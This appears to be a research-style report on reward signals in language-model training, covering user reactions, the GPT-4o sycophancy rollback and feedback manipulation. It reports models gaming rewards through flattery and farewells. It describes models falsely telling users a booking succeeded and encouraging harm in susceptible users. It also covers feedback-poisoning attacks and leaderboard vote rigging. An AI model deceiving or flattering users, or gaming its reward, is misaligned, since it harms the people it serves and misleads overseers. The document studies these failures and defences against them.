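Both studies use a single artificial judge with fixed preferences. They show how a policy exploits the gap between a reward model and the judge it is trained to predict, but they can't show what happens when the judgements come from a crowd whose members disagree. A gold model that rewards flattery would also score an increase in flattery as an improvement.

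### Rewards that a program can check

Rewards that can be checked avoid some of these problems. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes RLHF as one of three kinds of training that follow a language model's initial training on text. The first uses examples to teach the model to follow instructions. The second uses people's preferences, mostly to shape style and other qualities that are hard to measure. The third and newest is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks such as mathematics and programming. A single model can go through all three, so verifiable rewards supplement people's preferences.

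*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as evidence that simple rules can supply the reward when a program can check the output. But it notes that every new task still needs an answer, a test or some other criterion. People often provide this criterion, as the table shows.

| Task | Source of the reward | What people may still have to supply |
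|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem with a known answer | A rule that compares the answers | The correct answer |
| Programming | Software tests | The tests |
| Using a website, for example to book a table | A score for each part of the job and a verdict on the result | The criteria for both |
| Tone, style and safety | A reward model, or a language model acting as judge | Comparisons or written criteria |

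The third row comes from *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), which recommends judging an agent's effort separately from the result. An agent booking a table may do everything right and still fail because the restaurant is full. Rewarding only effort would be too generous, since the user has no table, while rewarding only success would punish the agent for something it couldn't control. The result is still judged by a human standard, namely whether a reasonable user would consider the job done.

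Safety training, personalisation and evaluation also still depend on preferences, according to Ghafouri and colleagues. Developers can save labour by having a language model judge answers by written criteria, but the choice of criteria can introduce its own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, from a list of 3,602 because they were likely to make a model judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained one version of a small model with criteria that stressed these values and another with criteria that played them down. After 1,000 steps, the first version gave undeserved agreement 2.95 percentage points more often. The effect is modest, and values picked at random pushed the model in either direction.

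### Consequences or judgements

Silver and Sutton want to base rewards on measured consequences wherever possible. For example, a language tutor's reward could depend on the student's exam results, and a materials-design agent's reward could depend on the strength of the material.

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that training an agent on human approval preserves human mistakes. An agent trained on expert answers 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's physics. People made progress by testing these beliefs against the world, which an agent that learns only what experts approve of cannot do.

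One objection is that many goals have no outcome to check. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and compared the task with naming the president of the United States. The question about the president has a right answer, but only people's opinions determine which poem is better. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) makes a broader point about science, design and policy, where people often start with only a partial or conflicting idea of success, so an agent can't measure progress towards the goal while they are still working it out.

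Silver and Sutton can answer part of this, because they count people's reports of their own experience as measured consequences. The two kinds of reward almost coincide for the poem, since reading it is the experience that matters and an annotator can do that in a minute. They differ much more for medical advice, because an annotator can say at once whether the advice sounds good, but the patient's health may take months to respond. Silver and Sutton's argument is therefore strongest for goals whose results come later and can be measured.

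Measured signals can also be wrong or incomplete. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* discusses the fitness assistant that Silver and Sutton proposed. If the assistant is rewarded for steps counted by a wearable tracker, it could earn more reward by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. Silver and Sutton suggest adjusting the reward to the user's reported satisfaction, which brings human judgement back in at a higher level. Their list of measurable signals also includes sales, visits and likes, which companies can collect from millions of users without hiring annotators.

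## User reactions as reward in deployed systems

Unlike paid annotators, the users of a finished product judge answers in passing, if at all. A thumbs-up, a heart, another message in the conversation or an accepted line of code can all become part of a reward. Users have an advantage over annotators because they asked the question and know what they wanted. However, they choose when to react, and their reasons may have little to do with the quality of the answer.

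### From a tap to a number

Recommender systems, which choose what a person watches or reads next, have long learned from such reactions. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a short-video service that computes its reward as

r = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₘvₘ

where each v is one kind of reaction, such as play time, a like or a share, and each w is its weight. With made-up weights of 0.01 per second of play and 1 per like, watching for 60 seconds without a tap is worth 0.6, while watching for 20 seconds and pressing like is worth 1.2. The service's developers chose the weights by studying how each reaction related to the time people later spent in the app.

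A chatbot writes new answers during training, and no user has reacted to them yet, so the developer needs a reward model that predicts the reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built one for Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, whose users can attach a heart to an answer. They collected a million answers with the conversations that led up to them and trained a model to estimate p, the probability of a heart. The loss for one answer is

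−[s ln p + (1 − s) ln(1 − p)]

where s is 1 if the user gave a heart and 0 if not. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one, so the researchers chose the training examples to make the share 10%. This inflates the predictions but keeps their order. An answer with a true chance of 0.1% gets a prediction of about 10%, and one with a chance of 0.2% gets about 18%.

Users also give hearts to single answers, whereas annotators usually compare two answers to the same prompt. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of comparisons, kept one answer from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on the pairs. The format of user feedback is therefore a smaller problem than its source.

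### Who reacts, and when

A reward model can predict hearts accurately and still misjudge answers. If only pleased users send hearts, then

P(heart) = P(user is pleased) × P(heart, if pleased)

Suppose a chatbot first asks a sensible question about what the user needs and then gives a full answer. Nine in ten users are pleased with each message, but only one in 5,000 of those pleased users sends a heart for the question, compared with one in 500 for the answer. The reward model correctly learns that the answer is ten times as likely to get a heart. A policy trained on its scores will learn to skip the question.

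At Meta AI, hearts clustered in conversations where people bonded with the chatbot, asked for recommendations or wanted help with personal writing. Users often sent one to end a conversation on a warm note. They rarely sent one to a chatbot that had turned them down, so the reward model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals. A few enthusiasts can also dominate the feedback, and contented users can fall silent, as both apparently happened with Cobot. (Some people abuse the buttons on purpose, which is a separate problem.)

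Users' next messages are another source of feedback, and they suggest much less satisfaction than hearts, which record only approval. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 replies from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. People who want a mistake corrected have to mention it, while satisfied people can move on to their next question.

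Peng and colleagues sorted users' replies into five levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction, and treated a relevant follow-up question as mild approval. They discarded replies with no clear opinion, which left 186,000 examples for training a reward model. They also fixed 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data, where users had complained about correct refusals. With the fix, the smaller of their two reward models ranked the proper refusal higher on 90.4% of sensitive prompts, compared with 28.5% without it. But the fix apparently also made the model favour refusing too often, since its accuracy on harmless prompts, where the helpful answer should rank higher, fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

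The experiment also supports using a large crowd. With the same number of examples, reward models did better when the feedback came from ten times as many users. The larger reward model scored 69.7% on the hardest part of a benchmark that tests whether style misleads a reward model, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight rivals. On another benchmark it scored 86.0%, below the best rival's 95.1%.

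The group then used its reward model to train a small language model with an online version of direct preference optimisation, in which the language model keeps writing new answers for the reward model to rank. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when an existing reward model did the ranking. No users tried the trained model, so it is unclear whether the people whose complaints supplied the training data would prefer it.

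### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure involving user reactions is an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model flatter people and also endorse their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May.

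OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

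A new signal can do this even if the old one is unchanged, because the policy learns from the total. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.6 higher. If the thumbs signal has half the weight of the primary one, the candid answer still leads by 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. At three quarters of the weight, the flattering answer leads by 0.05. For a policy that starts out giving both answers equally often, with the penalty β at 0.1, this increase in weight lowers the share of candid answers from about 73% to 38%. OpenAI's posts give no weights, so these numbers are invented, but they show how a modest change in weighting can have a large effect.

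The tests before release mostly looked good. OpenAI ran the model on standard sets of questions and ran an A/B test, which compares the behaviour of users given the new version with that of users who have the old one. The small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy as the problem, and the release process included no test for it. OpenAI relied on the favourable test results and released the update.

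The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI's A/B tests measure, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which the update had just added to the reward. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on this measure too.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the earlier and shorter of the two posts, blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In the second post, OpenAI also promised to:

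- add tests for sycophancy to the release process;
- block a release over problems of behaviour, even when A/B tests look good;
- give more weight to testers' impressions;
- let some volunteers try certain updates before release;
- announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

Both posts appeared within days of the rollback, too early to show whether any of this worked. OpenAI calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment, and it published no experiment that removed the thumbs signal and kept the other changes. The thumbs signal probably contributed, but how much is unknown.

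### Hearts and goodbyes

The Meta AI experiment is a clearer test, because its three versions of the chatbot differed only in the weight of the heart reward. All three also had a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both learned from annotators. Han and colleagues assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Measure | No heart reward | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
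|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users, relative to no heart reward | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average score from the helpfulness model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In a million prompts, these percentages amount to about 1,000, 1,097 and 1,280 hearts. The evidence for the larger gain is much stronger than for the smaller one, whose 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.7% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user can send many prompts and many hearts.

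Han and colleagues describe the falls in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these scores have no natural zero, so the differences between them are more informative than the percentages. If the drop were the same for every prompt, a drop of 0.25 would mean, by the Bradley-Terry formula, that annotators would prefer the original chatbot's answer about 56% of the time. For the smaller weight, they would prefer it about 52% of the time.

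The extra goodbyes are a case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward in a way its developers didn't intend. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The version with the highest heart weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when the user had typed something unclear. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

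But the word "bye" explains little of the 28% gain. If it doubles the chance of a heart, raising its share of answers from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to total hearts. Most of the gain probably came from a more cheerful tone, which was the most visible change, and the biggest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Users may have enjoyed the new tone, or it may merely have prompted more taps, and we can't tell which from the heart count.

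There was some evidence to support the choice of hearts. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week, after adjusting for some differences in how much they used it. However, people who already like a chatbot are likely both to send hearts and to come back, so making the chatbot better at collecting hearts may not bring more people back. The published A/B results report hearts but not how many users returned.

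### A reward that rose while engagement fell

Another team at Meta was more cautious about using reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from annotators' comparisons, and predicted user reactions supplemented it. After the public launch in July 2024, the team compared each new version with the current one in a week-long A/B test.

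The tests used two measures of engagement. Breadth is the average share of periods in the week in which a person used the product. Depth is the average amount of engagement among people who used it at least once. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch improved on the previous version. Version 11, for instance, raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%.

Version 12 was the exception. In the A/B test, breadth barely moved (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. Depth can fall because a new version attracts casual users, who bring down the average, but the flat breadth figure makes this explanation less likely. The team also tracked win rates, meaning how often a reward model scored the new version's answer above the old version's. Version 12 won 70.7% of comparisons on conversations from ordinary users, more than the 50% to 65% typical of successful versions, but only 43.7% on conversations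 from internal testing.

Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had over-optimised, moving into areas where the reward model's scores were unreliable. The pattern resembles the experiments with gold and proxy reward models, except that the drop appeared with real users. The team now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and tries to keep both below 65%, ideally near 60%. The next three versions followed this rule, and engagement rose again. One failure is weak evidence for a limit of 65% rather than, say, 68%.

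The team also decided not to use predicted reactions directly as reward in reinforcement learning. Apart from version 12's failure, it gives four reasons.

| Problem | What users do | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Ignore early clarifying questions and react to the final answer | To prefer long answers to questions |
| Ending bias | Press thumbs-up at the end, amid thanks and good wishes | To reward flattery and farewells |
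| Uneven ratios | Give different ratios of positive to negative reactions in different uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation | To recognise the use instead of judging the answer |
| Earlier turns | React to how the whole conversation has gone | To score the user's mood before the answer |

The last two problems can produce a reward model that is accurate on past data but poor at picking the better of two answers to the same message. The first two match what happened at Meta AI, where the model asked fewer questions and said goodbye more often.

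The team still uses predictions of whether the user will press thumbs-up and whether they will send another message within ten minutes to help rank several candidate answers. The model then learns to imitate the best one. This limits how much user reactions can change the model, since they can only favour answers that an existing model already gives. But the limit depends on how many times the developer repeats the process. Han and colleagues also picked the best of only four answers at a time, but the goodbyes still became more common over about 10,000 training steps.

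Users' conversations were useful even without their reactions. Depth was 10.6% higher when the team trained on prompts from the latest version's conversations than when it used prompts from older versions. The prompts can also cause problems. In one experiment, the researchers removed all emojis before the reward model scored an answer, so emojis could not raise the score, yet the average number per answer rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute this to the model copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

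### Playing time as reward

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, reports better results from direct reactions. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender that learns mainly from how long people play each video. Raw playing time would favour long videos, so the recommender compares each playing time with the same person's times for earlier videos of similar length. If someone plays a new one-minute video for 50 seconds, and that is at least as long as they played 18 of 20 earlier videos of about a minute, the new video scores 18/20, or 0.9. In each batch of training data, the top quarter of videos by this score count as +1. Any video the user explicitly disliked counts as −1, and the recommender ignores the rest.

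Users can react only to videos they have been shown, so the results depended on which recommender had chosen the videos in the training data. Training only on data from Kuaishou's older recommender lowered comments on the main app by 5.0% and video views by 0.9%, compared with the previous system, OneRec-V1. Training on about the same amount of data, but including reactions to OneRec's own recommendations, raised comments by 6.4% and views by 0.7%.

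The researchers then compared playing time with the learned reward model from OneRec-V1, which combines several goals into one score. The table gives changes relative to OneRec-V1 on the company's two apps.

| Measure | Main app, reward model | Main app, playing time | Lite app, reward model | Lite app, playing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.16% | +0.21% |
| Watch time | +0.54% | +0.61% | +0.50% | +0.17% |
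| Videos viewed | +0.51% | +0.65% | +0.46% | +0.06% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.8% | +4.0% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +11.3% | +4.0% |
| Forwards | +12.0% | +0.8% | +15.9% | +7.7% |

On the main app, the playing-time reward did slightly better on the first three measures. On the Lite app, it led only on time in the app, which Kuaishou treats as the most important measure. The reward model did much better on likes, comments and forwards on both apps. Using both rewards together on the main app gave 0.28% more time in the app and 7.0% more likes, but only 0.12% more watch time.

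The small leads may well be noise. The results table has no margins of error, but the same playing-time set-up also appears in the earlier test of OneRec's own recommendations. It raised time in the main app by 0.23% in that test and 0.30% in the later one, a larger difference than the 0.03 points between the two rewards. On the Lite app, the two tests gave 0.35% and 0.21%, again differing by more than the rewards did. The reward model leads on likes, comments and forwards whichever of the two tests it is compared with.

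In a separate test where OneRec-V2 handled every request from 1% of users, likes and comments rose by more than 12%, but views of videos without an established audience fell by 44.7% on the main app and 36.7% on Lite. Neither reward was designed to measure this drop. The new model also had a different architecture, so the reward may not have caused it. In the long run, though, a service that stops showing new videos will have fewer reactions to learn from.

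### Why both companies could be right

Kuaishou's positive result and Meta's warnings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the two companies' data differ. Every video that someone opens has a playing time, while only 1 in 1,000 messages from Meta AI gets a heart. Playing time therefore depends much less on who feels like reacting.

Kuaishou also measures what a viewer did with a particular video, whereas Meta's chat systems predict what a user would do with a new answer. A policy can find answers for which the prediction is wrong, and the OneRec researchers argue that measured feedback avoids this. Measuring does remove prediction errors, but playing time still may not reflect what viewers value. A recommender has fewer ways than a chatbot to exploit a mismatch between the reward and what users value, because it only chooses among existing videos, while a chatbot writes its own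 answers and can add a fond farewell to each.

The companies also tested their rewards differently. Kuaishou rewarded playing time, partly because it is closely related to time in the app, the main measure in its tests. Han and colleagues rewarded predicted hearts and tested the result by counting actual hearts. A test so close to the reward can show that training worked as intended, but it can hardly show that the intention was mistaken. For the AI characters, the main reward came from annotators and the test measured engagement, so the two could give different results, as they did for version 12. Version 12's failure is therefore more informative than another gain in hearts would have been.

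Even so, that team wanted to increase engagement, which may not be what users would want on reflection. A sycophantic companion that kept people talking longer would count as a success.

### Code that users keep

A user who accepts a bad suggestion from a coding assistant may have to repair it. The simplest reward would be +1 for an accepted suggestion and −1 for a rejected one. An assistant could score well under this rule by suggesting little more than closing brackets, which are easy to get right but save the user almost no work.

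*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method used in Tencent's CodeBuddy. It learns from the code programmers finally write instead of rewarding acceptance. When the assistant offers to fill a gap in a program, the system records the code before and after the gap and waits until the programmer moves on. It then treats whatever is in the gap as the correct answer, whether the programmer accepted, edited or ignored the suggestion. Another language model trims this code to a suitable length, and the assistant learns to imitate it.

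This is supervised learning and uses no reward, but it avoids part of the selection problem because programmers have to finish their code whether or not they feel like giving feedback. It also shows what the assistant should have written, which a rejection does not. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a programmer's final code can still be a hurried workaround.

Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent Cloud's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Outside users accepted 25.0% of the old model's suggestions and 37.6% of the new one's. Acceptance was used here only for evaluation, and it is an imperfect measure because the assistant also learned when to make no suggestion. If users accept 26 of 100 suggestions and the assistant stops making 27 of the rejected ones, the acceptance rate rises to 26/73, or about 36%, even though none of the suggestions improved.

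The assistant's share of all code written helps to rule this out. It rose from 35.2% to 38.3% inside the company and from 36.1% to 40.6% outside. The assistant therefore contributed more of the code as well as making fewer unwanted suggestions, though the improvement looks smaller than the acceptance rate implies. Neither measure shows whether the programs had fewer bugs or took less time to write.

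### What outsiders can check

Only the companies can run experiments on this scale, and random assignment makes their basic findings fairly credible. If Meta reports that a reward based on hearts produced more hearts among a million prompts, there is little reason to doubt it for that product at that time. The figures are harder to interpret. The CharacterFlywheel paper defines depth as an average of "aggregate engagement" without specifying whether this counts messages, minutes or something else. The Meta AI paper reports a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual changes in hearts across ten models, but its chart omits the numbers.

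Most of these tests were also short. Kuaishou's main test and those of the AI characters lasted a week, which may be too little time for the novelty of a style to wear off, as it could with Cobot's users. A chatbot that sends everyone love and good wishes might eventually irritate people, and researchers could not tell this from a week of rising heart counts.

Companies also choose what to publish and have more reason to announce gains than failures, so their reports of failure deserve somewhat more trust than their reports of success. OpenAI's account and both of Meta's describe rewards that favoured pleasing the user over helping, so the problem is probably not limited to one product. The three accounts are not fully independent, since two come from Meta and the later of those cites OpenAI's experience.

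Peng and colleagues used public conversations and released their code and data, so other researchers can retrain their reward model and check the effect of the 572 corrected labels. To check the company systems, an outside team would need access to the product's logs or permission to run its own A/B test with a measure the developers had not used as reward.

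## Manipulation by the crowd and of the crowd

Someone who knows that ratings change a model may rate dishonestly to steer it. A model trained on ratings may also learn to deceive or flatter the people who give them.

### Why judges exaggerate

Suppose five viewers each say how fast the tidying robot should drive, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the average. Their honest answers are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, so the robot drives at 5. If the viewer who wants 8 says 10 instead, the average rises to 5.4, which that viewer prefers. Without an upper limit on the scale, the same viewer could say 23 and raise the average to 8.

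The median, or middle answer, is also 5, and it stays at 5 whether the last viewer says 8, 10 or 23. That viewer can change it only by answering below 5, which would slow the robot down. So nobody gains by lying, but the median ignores how strongly people feel. In the earlier example with options A and B, the median judge prefers A, although B has the higher average benefit.

Asking for comparisons instead of numbers doesn't remove the incentive to lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two judges, which the table restates for the robot. One viewer cares only about speed and the other only about quiet. The developer learns each viewer's values from their comparisons and picks the way of driving with the higher total benefit.

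| | Balanced driving (speed 0.5, quiet 0.5) | Fast driving (speed 0.75, quiet 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the speed lover | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Benefit to the quiet lover | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both answer honestly | 1 | 0.75 |
| Apparent total if the speed lover pretends to hate quiet | 0.5 | 0.75 |

By pretending, the speed lover gets fast driving and gains 0.25, while the quiet lover loses 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that for one existing training method, a single dishonest judge can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad by feigning a strong preference about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone.

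### The price of strategyproof training

A training method is strategyproof if no judge can do better by answering dishonestly, whatever the others answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k judges achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, or 2% with fifty judges.

The proof uses a 1970s theorem about voting. If voters can't manipulate a rule, it must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. The first kind of rule fails when the other 49 judges want the opposite of what that voter wants. The second fails when both options are nearly worthless to everyone.

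The researchers avoid this result by adding assumptions and using a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much each judge values each feature, such as speed or quiet, and takes the median for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across the plausible medians. With d features and n comparisons from each judge, the limit on what a judge can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons roughly halve it.

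Leaving out constants and the effect of how well the comparisons cover the possible policies, the loss in average benefit is at most about

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

The first term comes from using the median instead of the average, and it shrinks as the crowd grows. The second comes from errors in estimating each judge's values, and it grows with the crowd. If the number of judges doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same.

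The method must also be able to set each feature independently, which is impossible if the robot gets louder as it speeds up. The proof relies on the median judge being close to the average one, so it would not cover a lopsided crowd like the one that split over A and B. These are theoretical guarantees for linear rewards, and they don't show how people would behave under such a rule.

Payments can also give judges a reason to answer honestly. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite several payment schemes, often based on the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism from auction theory, which charges people for the harm their answers do to others. In the robot example, a speed lover who pretends to hate quiet would owe the quiet lover's loss of 0.5 and keep 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. An honest speed lover would owe nothing and keep 0.5. But the developer has to measure benefits in money and charge people for giving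 feedback, and the researchers consider payments impractical in many real settings. They also cite a proposal that adjusts judges' weights over time, so that accurate judges gain influence instead of money.

### Poisoned feedback

The judges in these proofs want a result that suits them, but an attacker may want to plant a false claim. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one ordinary user could do this using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes. The simulated attacker could not write the model's answers or access the training system. The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, and KTO, a training method that learns from good or bad ratings of individual answers.

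The attacker supplied 10% of a training set of 2,000 examples. The model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice tests before training and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 80.7%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of the model's abilities would not have revealed the attack.

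The effect was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. With up to 5,000 training examples, up to 40% of them poisoned, it still gave its original answers about the animal and the news. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it repeated the false claim in 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to plant. With the original 10% share of poisoned examples, the trained model wrote insecure code in 60% of open-ended programming tasks, perhaps because it could already produce the insecure pattern and training only had to make that pattern more likely.

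The attack also depended on the training method. With direct preference optimisation, Hillel and colleagues report 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open-ended answers. They call this comparable to the results with KTO, but it looks considerably weaker.

Adding honest feedback did little to weaken the attack. In the financial news test, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false claim 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, because ordinary feedback is mostly about other subjects and doesn't counteract the false claim. If the subject is obscure, the attacker may be the only person giving feedback on it.

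This weakens several of the defences described earlier. Taking the median doesn't stop an attacker if nobody else has rated the subject. The trust values of Hosseini and colleagues would expose a judge who always votes against the crowd, but someone who votes honestly on most questions and lies about one could still earn high trust.

Limiting each user's influence, as Cobot's designers did, would help more. If the developer used at most 20 ratings from each account, an attacker would need ten accounts to supply 200, so the limit works only if accounts are hard to create, which requires some check on users' identities. Preventing users from writing the answers also helps. When the researchers put poisoned examples directly into the training data, the model repeated the false claim in 93% of open-ended answers.

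These experiments did not test a commercial company's filters, so they don't show that an attack on a deployed chatbot would succeed.

### Rigged votes on a public ranking

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, and the site fits Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes. A high rank is valuable advertising. Wen, Zhong and colleagues write in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that companies use such crowdsourced feedback to train their models as well as to evaluate and advertise them. A false vote can therefore end up in a reward model's training data, or lead developers to keep a change that made their model worse.

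Two studies from 2025 found that keeping models anonymous gives limited protection against people voting for a favourite. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), simple classifiers recognised a chosen model from its answers with more than 95% accuracy. In simulations, moving the fifth-ranked model up one place took 322 dishonest votes, and moving it to first place took 3,127. Because the site chooses models at random, the attacker had to enter about 206,000 prompts to move the model to first place.

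Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, showed that an attacker can also use matches in which the favoured model doesn't appear. Bradley-Terry scores depend on one another, so a vote against a close rival in any match can raise the favoured model's rank. They tested this by adding false votes to a copy of about 1.7 million real ones. When the attacker knew which models were in each match and added 20,000 votes, voting only in the favoured model's own matches raised it by 4 places on average, while voting in every match raised it by about 10. Some models gained places with only hundreds of votes. Adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the gain by only about one place.

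In a more realistic test with 25 models, the attacker had to guess their identities. The average gain was 3 or 5 places, depending on the strategy. Min and colleagues also tried three defences.

| Defence | Result | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend voters who keep repeating the same choice | Removed 80% of the gain from one simple attack | Does not catch attackers who vary their votes |
| Test whether a voter's pattern is unusual | Caught some strategies | Detection fell to 20% when about a fifth of the attacker's votes were normal, and the attack kept over 85% of its gain |
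| Discard votes that contradict the expected result | At its strictest, cut the gain from 9 or 10 places to 6 or 7 | Some of the rigging still works |

The third defence also removes honest votes. At the strictest setting, it discards any vote against a model with more than a 70% chance of winning. An underdog with a 25% chance should win a quarter of its matches, but the filter would discard all of those wins and so protect the existing ranking.

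Limits on use slow an attack. At 100 prompts a day, a single account would need more than five years to enter 206,000 prompts, but 206 accounts could do it in ten days. The site already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and it was adding logins and another bot test. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* concludes that these measures substantially raise the cost of an attack. In a note in the paper, the site's developers say they knew of no real attempt to rig the ranking.

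A company can gain an advantage without casting false votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let some developers, most notably Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, test many models privately without having to publish them all. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest-scoring one will land about 15 points above its true level, so publishing only that version overstates its quality.

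Proprietary developers also received 61.4% of the site's data, and the study estimates that training on such data can improve a model's rank significantly. The higher rank may partly reflect real improvement, but it can also come from fitting the tastes of the site's visitors, including their liking for undeserved agreement. Checking voters' identities would not prevent any of this, because the votes are genuine.

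### Models that target susceptible users

When a model learns from its users' reactions, some of them may reward bad behaviour. Suppose 98 of 100 users approve of honest advice and two approve only of encouragement to do something harmful. Giving everyone honest advice pleases 98 users, but a policy that can tell the groups apart and gives each what it approves of pleases all 100, so training on approval favours that policy.

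Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, now old model. The same model played the users and supplied their ratings, except in one setting, where GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings. The researchers collected conversations, trained the model on the best- and worst-rated ones with KTO, and repeated the process with the new model. The conversations were of four types.

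- In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage violence, theft and drug use when users wanted approval for them.
- When a flight or other booking failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks.
- In political conversations, it strongly agreed with users' opinions, however extreme.

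These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, even though the model had already had safety training. In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible, describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users and gave the others appropriate advice. The targeting did not depend on the exact wording of the descriptions. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

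The researchers designed the ratings to be exploitable, so the experiment doesn't show how often real users would reward such behaviour. They accept that one of the four settings is unrealistic, and conversations lasted only one or two turns. Later evidence from real users, in the GPT-4o update and Meta AI's test of hearts, is similar but much milder. Neither case showed a model singling out vulnerable people.

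Williams and colleagues tried two defences. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour, though they improved the model's results on standard safety tests. Those tests were a poor guide to the harmful behaviour because their questions did not come from susceptible users. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

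The second defence used GPT-4o-mini to judge each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. This helped in several settings, although no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking task, it stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model instead learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. Training can therefore still reward subtle manipulation after an outside judge has removed the obvious kind.

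### More convincing without being more correct

Paid annotators are harder to target individually because the model usually knows nothing about who will judge it, but it can still learn arguments that persuade most people. Wen and colleagues tested this with human judges and two models, Llama-2-7B for questions about long texts and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. Both models are old and small by current standards.

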